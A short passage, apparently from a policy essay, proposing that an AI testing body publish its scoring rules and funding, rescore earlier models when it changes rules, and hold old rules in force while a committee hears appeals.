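The testing body could keep its questions secret and still publish its time limits, scoring rules and funding sources. Whenever it changed a rule, it could rescore the stored results of earlier models and publish which verdicts would have changed. In the 24-hour limit example, outsiders would then see that at least six successful break-ins now counted as failures. The consensus committee could hear appeals against such changes, and the old rule should stay in force until the committee rules on them. Otherwise a developer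 could release a model under the weaker rule before the committee had met.
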